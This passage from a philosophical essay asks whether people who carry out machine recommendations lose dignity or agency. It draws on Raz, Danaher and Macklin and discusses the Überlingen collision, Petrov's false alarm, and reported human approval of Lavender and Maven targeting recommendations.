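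Philosophers distinguish moral agents, who have duties and can answer for what they do, from moral patients, to whom others have duties and who can be harmed or helped. Most adults are both. In a 2019 paper on robots and moral patiency, John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, argued that as machines take over more work and decisions, people will become less able and less willing to act as responsible agents, and will live mainly as patients. His worry would apply to the analyst after she went home. The machines do not have to be hostile to have this effect, and it may happen faster if they are very helpful.

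Danaher was chiefly concerned with liberal democracies, whose values presuppose that citizens are responsible agents. An argument about dignity needs an extra premise, which comes first here:

1. An adult's dignity includes her standing as someone who acts and answers for her acts.
2. As machines take over decisions, people become less able and willing to act in this way.
3. They then live mainly as recipients of what machines do for them.
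4. So they lose part of what their dignity requires, however good the benefits are.

On this argument, the former analyst could have lost something important even if she now had a pension, a safe house and a message every evening saying that the war is going well. The argument fits her much less well while she is at her screen, because an executor does more than receive benefits. She acts, and may be blamed, without the power that normally goes with acting.

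Newborn babies pose a problem for Premise 1. A newborn is a moral patient and not a moral agent, yet has as much dignity as anyone else, so being a patient cannot be an indignity in itself. One could reply that treating an adult like a baby insults her, even though it does not insult a baby. This reply holds for a hospital that makes choices for a competent patient without asking her. But Danaher's scenario could come about simply because millions of people accept convenient help. Nobody would then have treated anyone else like a baby, so there might be a great loss without anyone having been wronged.

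It also matters how much of life the machines take over. Most people never decide whether to bomb a house, and their dignity does not suffer for it. Losing this one kind of decision cannot make the former analyst a mere patient if she still raises her children, votes and argues with her neighbours. Brownsword considers a similar reply to worries about technology that leaves people no option but to comply, which is that locks and safes have prevented wrongdoing for centuries and still left people plenty of chances to do the right thing freely. He answers that a state that managed behaviour through technology everywhere would differ from a householder with a lock. That seems right, but the argument then becomes a prediction about a whole society and hardly applies to one analyst or one army.

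### Whether "dignity" adds anything to "autonomy"

In a 2003 *British Medical Journal* editorial, "Dignity is a useless concept", the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that in medical ethics "dignity" means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. That respect already requires doctors to obtain informed consent and protect confidentiality. If she is right, we should be able to remove "dignity" from each argument without losing anything.

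We can state the argument from moral skill without the word "dignity". "Delegation wears away people's capacity for moral judgment" is already a complete and serious complaint, and adding the word only makes it sound more solemn. The same is true of Danaher's argument, which he stated without the word. Both arguments may be good reasons to limit delegation, but they do not support step 4.

The Kantian argument is different, because Kant and Macklin do not mean quite the same thing by "autonomy". Doctors respect a patient's autonomy by respecting her informed choices, whatever they are. An analyst who volunteered with full information would have no complaint about autonomy in this sense, but could still have one about dignity. In 1995, France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on "dwarf-throwing" in Morsang-sur-Orge, ruling that the event violated human dignity. Manuel Wackenheim,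 the man being thrown, had agreed to it and fought the ban. He later told the United Nations Human Rights Committee that dignity meant having a job.

The concept of dignity can therefore add something to that of informed choice, though the person it protects may not want the protection. Saxon accepts this, since he wants limits on the transfer of responsibility to weapons even if those limits rest on "principled paternalism".

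We can also add a less paternalistic point. Imagine two analysts who have equally little control over strikes. One is a trainee who knows that her approvals do not count. The other has been told that she makes the decisions, and the army has told a court the same thing. Only the second can complain that the army claims to respect her judgment while making sure that she cannot use it. Macklin could rightly reply that "respect for persons" already covers this complaint. The disagreement would then be about which term to use, and step 4 would be equally true if it used her term.

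The table shows how each argument fares when its conclusion is that someone has wronged the person who acts.

| Argument | "Nobody can lose dignity" | "Delegating is a choice" | "Relief is a benefit" | "Dignity adds nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used merely as a means (Kant) | Survives | Survives if the institution deceives her, doubtful if she is a fully informed volunteer | Survives, since a benefit does not excuse the deception | Survives, unless "respect for persons" says the same |
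| Unendorsed decisions (Susienka) | Survives | Survives if somebody else delegated for her | Survives for executors, who get little relief | Survives only as a complaint about how others treat her |
| Lost moral skill (Saxon, Schwarz, Vallor) | Survives if reworded | Weakened | Weakened | Fails |
| Life as a recipient (Danaher) | Survives only where someone treats adults as unable to act | Fails if people choose freely | Fails for one kind of decision, may survive for a whole life | Fails |

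The Kantian argument is the strongest, but only because it depends so heavily on the army deceiving people about who made the decision. An army could answer it by telling the analyst, the courts and the public that the software picks the houses and that she is there to catch obvious mistakes, such as a photograph of a hospital. Nobody would then be using her signature to pass off a machine decision as hers. Susienka could still object that a man had died without anyone endorsing the judgment that he should, but it would be harder to say that the army had wronged the analyst.

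## Whether obeying a machine differs from obeying orders, rules or experts

If the army were that open about her job, the analyst would be much like millions of other people who carry out decisions they did not make. Soldiers obey orders, clerks apply rules, and patients take the pills their doctors prescribe. Most of them could not fully explain why their actions are right, and some of those actions are grave, as when a soldier kills a man because an officer told him to. Yet hardly anybody says that these people lose their dignity by doing so. So either the analyst has no complaint, or the soldier, the clerk and the patient have one too. This objection threatens step 1 of the argument, that anyone who performs a grave act should do so on their own judgment, because armies seem to depend on exceptions to it.

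Ferreira's *Inscrutable processes* defends reliance on algorithms by arguing that people accomplish more when they divide up the work of deliberating, and that many of them must then follow guidance they cannot check. Ferreira calls this "mere conformity", as opposed to the "knowing conformity" of someone who understands why the guidance is right. A child who avoids the stove because her parents said so is as safe from burns as one who understands heat. A bank manager who lets an algorithm sort loan applications is in the first child's position, but so is a court that accepts another court's conclusion without examining the reasoning.

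Ferreira concedes that merely conforming to guidance is second best, because people who do not know why it is right cannot extend it to new cases. He also worries about machines that generalise wrongly, such as the skin-cancer programs that associated cancer with the rulers often present in photographs of malignant lesions. But if people acted only on what they understood, they could achieve only what they could work out for themselves.

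His defence assumes that the process works and has a worthwhile end, so it does not cover obedience to whatever software an army buys. He also makes an exception for practices that aim at the participants' own understanding, such as education and perhaps legal judgment. If killing should also be an exception, dividing up the deliberation would defeat that aim.

### Raz on when to obey

In *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, Gur (2024) explains the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff's claim that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. For Wolff, a free person may do what an officer orders if she thinks it right, but never simply because he ordered it. If Wolff is right, the soldier's obedience to an officer is wrong and so is the analyst's obedience to a machine, so his claim gives no reason to single out machines.

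The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a more forgiving account, which consists of three claims:

- **Dependence.** A directive should be based on reasons that already apply to the person who receives it.
- **Pre-emption.** The directive replaces those reasons when she decides what to do, instead of being one more reason to weigh.
- **Normal justification.** A directive has authority over her if she is likely to do better by the reasons that already apply to her by following it than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

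Simple arithmetic supports pre-emption, even though it sounds like an abdication. Suppose a machine makes the right choice between two options in 95 cases out of 100, and a person does so in 80. If she follows the machine only when she agrees with it, she will still be right in only 80. To be right in 95, she has to follow it even when she thinks it is wrong. Raz's example is an arbitrator whom two people ask to settle a dispute. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz's explanation that the arbitrator's decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends". If the two people weighed those reasons again afterwards, they would reopen the dispute.

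The normal justification thesis does not require a directive to come from a person. A reliable machine could satisfy it, and someone who followed the machine for that reason would be using her own judgment in choosing to follow it.

But Raz adds conditions that are harder for the analyst to meet. One, which Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, is that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate. The analyst cannot do this if nobody finds out which strikes were mistakes. Raz also excludes matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Many people would include choosing a spouse among these, even if a program could choose better.

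Applying Raz's test to the score of 91 raises another problem. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives reasons to do something. An excellent record of identifying fighters would give the analyst a reason to believe that the man is a fighter, but it would not show that the software can reliably judge whether to bomb his house. That decision also depends on who else is at home, whether soldiers could capture him and what the strike would achieve.

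### Two instructions over Überlingen

Airliners carry a machine with a much better claim to practical authority, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It picks up signals from nearby aircraft and recalculates every second how soon each will reach its closest point. At high altitude, it warns the crew about 48 seconds before that point and gives an instruction, such as "climb, climb", about 35 seconds before it. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so when one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend".

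On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were converging at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was also handling a late arrival at another workstation while his colleague rested. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, gives the following sequence.

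| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS instructs them to climb, but they descend | TCAS instructs the crew to descend, and they do |
| 29 | Controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS calls for a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew report their descent, but the controller does not notice |
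| 8 | TCAS calls for a faster climb | |

All 71 people died, including the Boeing's pilots, who had done what the machine told them.

A pilot with no official function on the Tupolev's flight pointed out that TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, was instructing them to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS instructions, yet treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions. International rules left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given the two crews, because the system did not send them to the ground.

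The BFU investigators thought the rules gave pilots too much freedom. They accepted that a pilot should in principle have the final say, but added that he "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". They recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to follow the system even against a controller's instructions, unless this would be too dangerous. According to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a website for pilots, ICAO now agrees that the system takes precedence.

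Crews have not always complied with the system. In 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. One crew had first followed the system, then returned to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss findings that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum.

### Whether these pilots are disempowered

A pilot who climbs because a machine instructs her to is an executor by the definition used so far, and more than seventy lives may depend on what she does. Still, it would be very odd to tell her that obeying it had injured her dignity.

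One explanation is that she has little effective power to lose. According to the BFU report, a crew cannot reliably judge another aircraft's height, speed or direction by sight at night. The machine lets her avoid collisions that she could not otherwise avoid.

Two pilots also have to coordinate. If they cannot communicate, and each independently climbs with probability *p* or else descends, the chance that they choose the same direction is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never less than one half. Thinking harder does not help unless they share a rule that distinguishes between them.

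The rule need not come from a machine. A Russian rule required a pilot who saw another aircraft on his left at the same height to descend, and one who saw it on his right to climb. Over Überlingen, this would have sent the Tupolev down and the Boeing up, the reverse of the machines' instructions. Either the Russian rule or the machines' instructions could have saved everybody if both crews had followed the same one. This reasoning doesn't apply to the analyst, because nobody else's choice has to fit with hers.

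Everyone on both aircraft would also want the pilot to follow the instruction, but the man in the house would hardly want the analyst to follow hers.

The pilots are therefore executors without being disempowered, and step 4 is too broad if it covers them. One fix is to count an act as "grave" only if it imposes a serious loss on someone, as a military strike or a prison sentence does. But a soldier who kills under orders still commits a grave act in this sense, so anyone who objects to the analyst's position but not to the soldier's needs to find a difference between obeying a machine and obeying a commander.

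### Asking why and arguing back

Ferreira accepts that obeying a person differs in an important way from obeying a machine, because we can at least in principle discuss other people's reasoning with them, which is impossible with the most inscrutable algorithms. A soldier, for example, can ask his commander for reasons. But in practice many hierarchies also prevent such discussion. Soldiers under fire have no time for it, and a clerk may apply a statute whose drafters are all dead.

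The clerk who applies a rule can read it, and she has to work out whether the person in front of her falls under it. The analyst gets only a result, because the software has already done the interpretation that rules leave to the people who follow them. The analyst is in the position of a clerk who is handed a pile of decided cases to stamp.

An army could add a program that generates explanations. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) note the criticism that such programs only rationalise decisions after the fact. Commanders rationalise too, but when a commander gives a reason, his soldiers can hold him to it next time. The philosopher Lazar argues that, with rare exceptions, power is legitimate only if the powerful can adequately explain their decisions to those on whose behalf they act. On this view, the army would owe citizens an explanation even if no analyst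 asked for one.

A commander can also change his mind. If a soldier radios that there are children in the house, a decent officer may call off the attack. In many human organisations, though, reports from below can't change an order, and Wiener was criticising these organisations when he complained about orders that only travel downwards.

TCAS responds to how the aircraft move but cannot take account of a pilot's objections. When the Tupolev failed to climb, the system called for a faster climb. It could reverse the two crews' instructions only under strict conditions, such as the aircraft already being more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, because frequent reversals would have damaged pilots' trust in it. A person who knew that the Tupolev was committed to descending could have told the Boeing to climb. An army could provide a similar safeguard by letting the analyst suspend a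 strike and report what she has noticed to an officer with the power to cancel it, though she would then be persuading the officer, not the machine.

### Someone to answer, and duties in both directions

A court cannot try software for an unlawful order as it could try an officer, but it can try the people who chose to rely on the software. Leveringhaus (2022) argues in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* that people who deploy an autonomous weapon knowing that it may behave unpredictably impose a risk, so it would be strange if they did not have to answer for the damage. He adds that states can pay compensation when blaming individuals is difficult. After the Überlingen mid-air collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide in 2007.

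Someone can be answerable for a machine's decision, just as for a human order, and Arendt thought many bureaucracies had no such person. Who answers matters to the person carrying out the decision. A soldier carries less of the burden when his officer answers for the order, but an analyst who follows software may carry more than her share because her name is in the log. An army could prevent this by naming, in advance, the officer who answers for the decision to follow the software.

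A relation of mutual duty is harder to replace. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, by Star and Delmas, discusses Stephen Darwall's criticism of Raz. Darwall thinks that having authority over someone means having the standing to make demands of her and hold her to account, which takes more than giving good advice. Being brilliant with money does not give a neighbour the right to order anyone to save. If Darwall is right, the analyst may have good reason to follow the software, but she cannot owe it obedience. She would owe any duty to obey to her commander, who has duties to her in return, including not to order crimes and not to waste her life.

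Raz later took up the related objection that political authority presupposes a special bond between a government and the people it governs. Some hierarchies lack such a bond, as when people under foreign occupation have to obey thousands of orders from the occupying army. The analyst's commander could fulfil his duties to her by training her properly and telling her what the software cannot detect. The Tupolev's crew shows why training matters, since none of them had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator.

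People around a machine can therefore supply much of what a good commander provides. In the analyst's unit, however, their reasons and responsibility would mostly concern the decision to use the software, and perhaps nobody would have a reason to destroy this house. Obeying the software would differ in this respect from obeying an officer who chose the house himself, but not from obeying one who passed on a list from headquarters without reading it.

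### Orders a soldier must refuse

Soldiers also have a legal duty to refuse some orders. In October 1956, an Israeli border police commander ordered his men to shoot anyone who broke a new curfew. They shot dozens of residents of the village of Kafr Qasim who were coming home from work and did not know about it. An Israeli military court held in 1958 that soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, which it described as one with a black flag flying over it. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, superior orders are similarly no defence if the order was manifestly unlawful, and every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity counts as manifestly unlawful.

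So the law lets a soldier leave most of the judgment to his officer, but it always requires him to consider what he is being told to do. Leveringhaus goes further and argues that human agency in war lies in the ability to refuse an order. He points out that soldiers have often chosen not to fire on the enemy, sometimes out of pity, even when killing was permissible. He thinks only large humanitarian gains would justify replacing soldiers with weapons that cannot refuse.

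The analyst has the same legal duty and the same formal power to refuse, but she has less information to judge by. Anyone could see from the wording of the Kafr Qasim order what was wrong with it, whereas the software's recommendation to bomb a schoolteacher's house looks exactly like its recommendation to bomb a commander's. Some soldiers already have this problem, such as gun crews who receive only coordinates. Because the duty covers only glaring cases, the analyst could fulfil it for 960 houses in a shift without judging whether any of them should be destroyed.

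Civilian jobs have milder exceptions to obedience. A pharmacist should question a prescription for ten times the usual dose, and a pilot may disregard the collision-avoidance system TCAS if following it would endanger the aircraft. An army could write a similar exception into its rules, listing signs that a strike would be unlawful, such as the presence of a hospital or people surrendering. This would work only if the analyst's screen showed enough detail to notice those signs.

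### Petrov's false alarm

In September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel responsible for notifying the leadership, declared a false alarm. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected on clouds for missiles. They suggest that Petrov's decision can count as disobedience in a system that favoured protocol, and ask whether AI systems in control of dangerous weapons could allow such disobedience.

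Petrov later said that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that ground radar showed nothing. He also admitted that he had been far from certain. But he could assess this particular warning as well as the system's general reliability, and the radar gave him evidence that did not depend on the satellites. The analyst with thirty seconds and a photograph lacks both independent evidence and Petrov's knowledge of what to expect.

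How sensible it was to doubt the warning also depended on how likely an attack was. Suppose the system gave a false alarm on one night in a thousand and never missed an attack. If the chance of an attack on any given night was one in a million, about 999 of every 1,000 alarms would be false, compared with about half if the chance was one in a thousand.

This one case shows that an officer in a strict hierarchy can, under enormous pressure and for good reasons, refuse to obey a machine, but not how often officers would do so or how often they would be right. Petrov is known because he was right, but the instructor on the Tupolev also preferred another source to the machine, and the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected a correct identification. Nor does the case prove that Petrov prevented a war, since the Soviet leaders might have doubted the warning too. Deciding whether operators should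 be free to disregard warnings requires knowing how often they disregard true ones.

### When following a machine is compatible with agency

The cases suggest five conditions under which a person can follow a machine and still act on her own judgment and for her own reasons.

1. She does better by the reasons that already apply to her when she follows the machine than when she decides for herself. This is Raz's normal justification thesis.
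2. She can know this. Raz requires it as well, and Ferreira thinks that the only way to judge an inscrutable process is by its results.
3. Deciding for herself is not more important in this matter than deciding correctly. This condition is also Raz's.
4. She can recognise cases in which she ought to refuse, and has the time and authority to do so. This is an inference from the law on unlawful orders and the exception in the rule for pilots, and not part of Raz's account.
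5. The people who tell her to follow the machine are open about the fact that it makes the decision, and they answer for the results. This is also an inference, based on the case of the army that passes off machine decisions as the analyst's own.

A trained pilot following TCAS meets all five conditions. An army could do a lot to help the analyst meet most of them by checking the results of its strikes, showing her more evidence, giving her more time and being honest about her role. But if deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly when the decision is whether to kill, she could not meet condition 3 however accurate the software became. A soldier who fires only because an officer told him to would also fail it, so anyone who uses this condition to object to obeying the machine has to think worse of ordinary military obedience than most people do.

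## Weapons that recommend targets for people to approve

Real armies already employ people in much the same position as the analyst. They work with a decision-support system, and officially nobody attacks a target until a person has approved it. The word "executor" fits these people more literally than anyone else on the human-control spectrum, because they take part in every attack, and each time the machine's recommendation may already have determined what they will do. A drone pilot may have chosen her own target, and someone who switches on a weapon that attacks without further approval has no part in the attack itself.

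### From phone records to an air strike

The best-known system of this kind is Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain how they think it works. The software combines data on phones, movements, payments, messages and family ties. It then gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group or be close to one. Somebody sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a target.

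Rehak, a computer scientist, says the system uses positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, software learns from examples of one kind, here people the army already believes to be militants, and from a much larger group whom nobody has classified. It then looks for unclassified people who resemble the first group. Nobody has to label anyone a civilian, which saves work but makes mistakes hard to count. An unclassified man with a high score may be a militant the army had missed or a civilian whose data looks similar, and only an investigation of him could settle which.

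The resemblance can be slight. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch found Israeli military publications describing methods that could link someone to an armed group through shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone or address. People in a war zone often move house and borrow phones. Human Rights Watch said it could not establish exactly which data Lavender uses.

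The threshold matters as much as the scoring. Suppose 10,000 people score above 90 and 5 per cent of them are civilians, while another 20,000 score between 80 and 90 and 30 per cent of them are civilians. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 would triple the list but raise the number of civilians on it from 500 to 6,500, and the officers approving the names would see the same screen as before.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes another program, "Where's Daddy?". It tracks thousands of people at once and alerts a targeting officer when one of them gets home. The officer then marks the house for bombing. One of Abraham's sources said that people simply copied and pasted names from the lists. A separate system, called Habsora in Hebrew and the Gospel in English, suggests buildings and other objects as targets.

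The table shows what someone who approves targets from a system like this could find out at each step.

| Step | What she gets | What she could check | What she is unlikely to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | A selection of records | The raw records, if she has access and time | What the army never collected |
| Scoring | A number | Whether it matches what she knows of the person | Which patterns produced it, and how many civilians share them |
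| Setting the threshold | A list of names | Whether a name is on the list | How many more mistakes a lower threshold lets in |
| Finding the person | An alert that he is at home | Recent pictures of the house | Who has his phone, and who else is inside |
| Approving | A name, a place and perhaps a suggested weapon | Glaring errors | Whether he is really a fighter |
| Striking | A report that the bomb hit | Video of the damage | Who died |

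She could learn much of what is in the last column if somebody investigated, but each investigation takes time, and armies buy these systems to save time.

### What six officers said

Abraham's account of Lavender comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to the officers, an internal assessment found that about one in ten identifications was wrong, and some of the people marked had only a loose connection to an armed group or none.

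In those 20 seconds, the officer mainly checked that the target was a man. Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) explains that officers assumed any woman on the list was there by mistake. This check could save a woman whom the software had marked, but not a civilian man, because he and a commander would both pass it. Among men, the officer approved every recommendation, right or wrong, so he would score zero on Youden's index, which measures how well a reviewer tells the two apart.

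The officer said he did "dozens" of targets a day, which was not enough to force him to hurry. Fifty targets at 20 seconds each take about 17 minutes. If he had spent an eight-hour shift on them, he would have had more than nine minutes for each. He presumably had other work, which somebody had decided was more important.

Spending an hour on each of the 37,000 names on the list would take 154 people about a month, working eight hours a day. Skilled analysts may have been scarce, and an hour might not be enough. Still, a large army could probably have given each case far more than 20 seconds if it had been willing to wait.

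### What the Israeli military denies

In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) say it is completely false that these systems select targets autonomously or that the army uses them to attack unlawfully. The statement describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence and denies that it is a list of people whom the army may attack. The IDF say the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research. By their account, the analyst must examine the basis of each suggestion independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

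+972 Magazine agrees that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza. Both sides say that software points to possible targets and that a person has to approve them. They disagree about what the person does before approving, which is the subject of step 2 of the argument.

The military's statement is weaker evidence on that question than it looks, because most of it describes what the rules require, and officers may not follow them. The military also says in the statement that the tools reduce errors, but it gives no figures. In November 2023, according to a report archived by the AI Incident Database, the military had acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". This can be consistent with its later denials if "target" means a suggestion in the acknowledgment and an object that officers have approved in the denials.

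Requiring several people to approve a target is a safeguard only if they work independently. If three reviewers each independently catch half of the mistakes, one mistake in eight gets through. If the second and third sign after checking only that the first has signed, half of the mistakes get through.

The officers' testimony has weaknesses too. Six people cannot describe a whole army, readers cannot question them, and they may have had reasons to blame a machine for what they did. But an officer trying to make himself look better would be unlikely to say that he approved killings after 20 seconds.

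### What later reporting has added

Later reporting has added more testimony than documents. In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor premiered *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Israeli military's shorthand for collateral damage. Two dozen soldiers in the film describe the policy on civilian casualties and the use of AI in targeting. One says that Gaza became "a factory of targets" (Lonsdorf, 2026, *Amid international acclaim, Gaza documentary 'NAZA' faces backlash at home in Israel*).

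The soldiers are anonymous again. The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026) reports that the journalist Raviv Drucker, who had seen the film, doubted that anyone could have verified some of its claims. Abraham replied that the filmmakers had verified the soldiers' identities and the cases they discussed, and that editors at The Guardian, which produced the film, had access to the raw material. Jewish News' *New documentary about IDF strikes in Gaza causes anger in Israel* reports that the military's spokesman, Effie Defrin, called the claims in the promotional material inaccurate and asked to see the whole film so that he could answer each one.

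Abraham also wrote the 2024 report, so the film does not confirm it independently. Testimony that Yaniv Kubovich gathered for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, which Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises, comes closer to independent confirmation. Former intelligence personnel told him that the army had greatly loosened its rules after 7 October 2023 and had brought in reservists with no intelligence training to look for minor targets. But one of the former personnel said that these reservists marked people who had displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook, which does not require Lavender.

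These reports make it much more likely that the rules were permissive. They are weaker evidence of how long officers typically looked at a recommendation or how often the software was wrong. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, published in October 2026, still treats the quality of human scrutiny as unresolved and notes that nobody has independently audited the error rate.

### Maven in the American armed forces

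The United States has a similar system, and many more people use it. Project Maven began in 2017 as a way to find objects in drone footage. Google withdrew after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir later built a much broader platform, the Maven Smart System.

Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Maven combines data from more than 150 sources, including satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. It draws yellow boxes around possible targets, and blue outlines around friendly forces and places the military must not strike. Another component suggests which aircraft or other platform should attack each target, and with what munition, so a person can be left to approve both the target and the means of attack.

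In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo to make Maven a permanent programme with stable funding. The Croatian outlet tportal, relaying Reuters, reported that American forces had already used it in thousands of strikes on Iran. By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). This may be convenient, but it could make a recommendation harder to check, because a second analysis from the same platform might only repeat the first one's mistake. Stanislav Petrov, by contrast, could compare the satellites' warning with separate ground radar.

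Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets. The defence act for 2026 classes authorising targets and launches as an "inherently governmental" function, according to an article that SoylentNews reposted. The same article quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then in charge of the agency that ran Maven, as saying that it would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. He was talking about intelligence products, not strike approvals, but an officer who relied on one could be the first person to think about its contents.

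None of this shows how carefully people review the recommendations, and the public figures allow for both hurried and careful review. Whitworth said Maven could generate 1,000 recommendations an hour. If twenty people divided them up, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, Maven reportedly helped to process 1,000 targets. Twenty people working around the clock could have spent almost half an hour on each. Nobody has published how many people reviewed those targets or for how long, and Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

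*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 strike in Syria. A farm worker called Barakat was riding home with two friends while American forces were raiding the nearby hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat lost an arm and his friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never published the results of a second review.

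The commander would not have known about the vehicle without Maven, but Maven did not show who was in it. He may still have judged for himself that the vehicle threatened the raid. If so, he was not simply carrying out a machine's decision, and the deaths resulted from a human judgment made on very little evidence.

Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians. The Intercept's version of his article is headlined *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The software did not necessarily cause the rise, because an army can change its rules or strike more often at the same time, and the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven assisted is still classified. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the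 deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but his opinion is not evidence that software proposed the school as a target.

### Killing as a system

*Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) disputes a claim often made in defence of military AI, that machines will kill more humanely because they feel no rage or fear. Renic and Schwarz reply that people have carried out some of the worst killing in history calmly. They object to "intensified systematization", in which an army is chiefly concerned with classifying people and eliminating them efficiently, but not to the organisation that armies have always had. They argue that intensified systematization degrades the people who kill as well as those they kill.

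Their examples include the Boer War, in which British commanders measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, wounded and captured, and the American body count in Vietnam. They also discuss the Nazi camps, though they deny any moral equivalence with autonomous weapons.

To explain how killers are degraded, they use the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes in 1973.

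- **Authorisation.** When an authority approves violence, people further down stop asking whether it is right. Renic and Schwarz think that a machine can acquire this kind of authority because it seems neutral and superior, and because automation bias makes even senior officers reluctant to challenge it.
- **Routinisation.** Dividing the work into repeated steps leaves fewer moments when a moral question could come up, and people concentrate on doing their own step well.
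- **Dehumanisation.** Killers come to see their victims as less than human. Kelman thought they also lose something themselves, because they no longer act on their own values or their own view of the consequences.

Renic and Schwarz compare the resulting operator to an ".exe module", named after the type of file that a computer runs on command. They are writing about autonomous weapons, which a person at most supervises, but it seems fair to extend the comparison to someone who must approve each target. The officer who approved dozens of targets a day had a routine that his superiors had authorised. Another officer, who had lost people on 7 October, said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier" (quoted from Abraham's report in TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*).

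This is only one man's remark, but it counts against the idea that an emotionless machine restrains angry people, because the machine made it easier for him to act while he was grieving.

It is less clear that they are describing an injury to the killer's *dignity*. Renic and Schwarz sometimes say that systematic killing erodes the killer's moral status. If moral status means a person's basic worth, this cannot be right, since nobody can lose that. If it means moral agency, the claim is much more plausible, but then their argument is mainly about how people come to kill with less restraint. Kelman writes that the perpetrator "is deprived of personal agency", but also that he "allows himself to be buffeted about". The first description makes him a victim, while the second makes him partly responsible. Step 4 requires something like the first, but the conclusion that restraint weakens follows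 from either.

### Old bureaucracies and new quotas

Armies turned killing into office work long before they had software that recommends targets. Renic and Schwarz agree, and quote an American intelligence source who told The Intercept that a person hunted by armed drones was just a "selector" to an analyst. They also note that the American drone programme dehumanised people mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts of drone warfare stress how intimate and distressing it is. So a person working in a killing bureaucracy can still see the target as a person, perhaps because she has watched him for days, but someone who sees a score for 20 seconds has less chance to do so.

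This reply shows that machines did not create the problem, but not that the problem is harmless. A clerk who stamped typed lists of names for bombing was in much the same position as the officer using Lavender, and he might have had the same complaint. Calling him an executor would mean extending the term from machines to paperwork.

The older procedures were slow, which was an accidental advantage. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that its intelligence had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that in the May 2021 operation the machine produced 100 in a day. At 50 a year, someone would have about a week to work on each target, and a colleague would have time to raise a doubt. Renic and Schwarz cite the scholar John Emery, who calls such delays "meaningful inefficiencies" because they allow time for moral thought.

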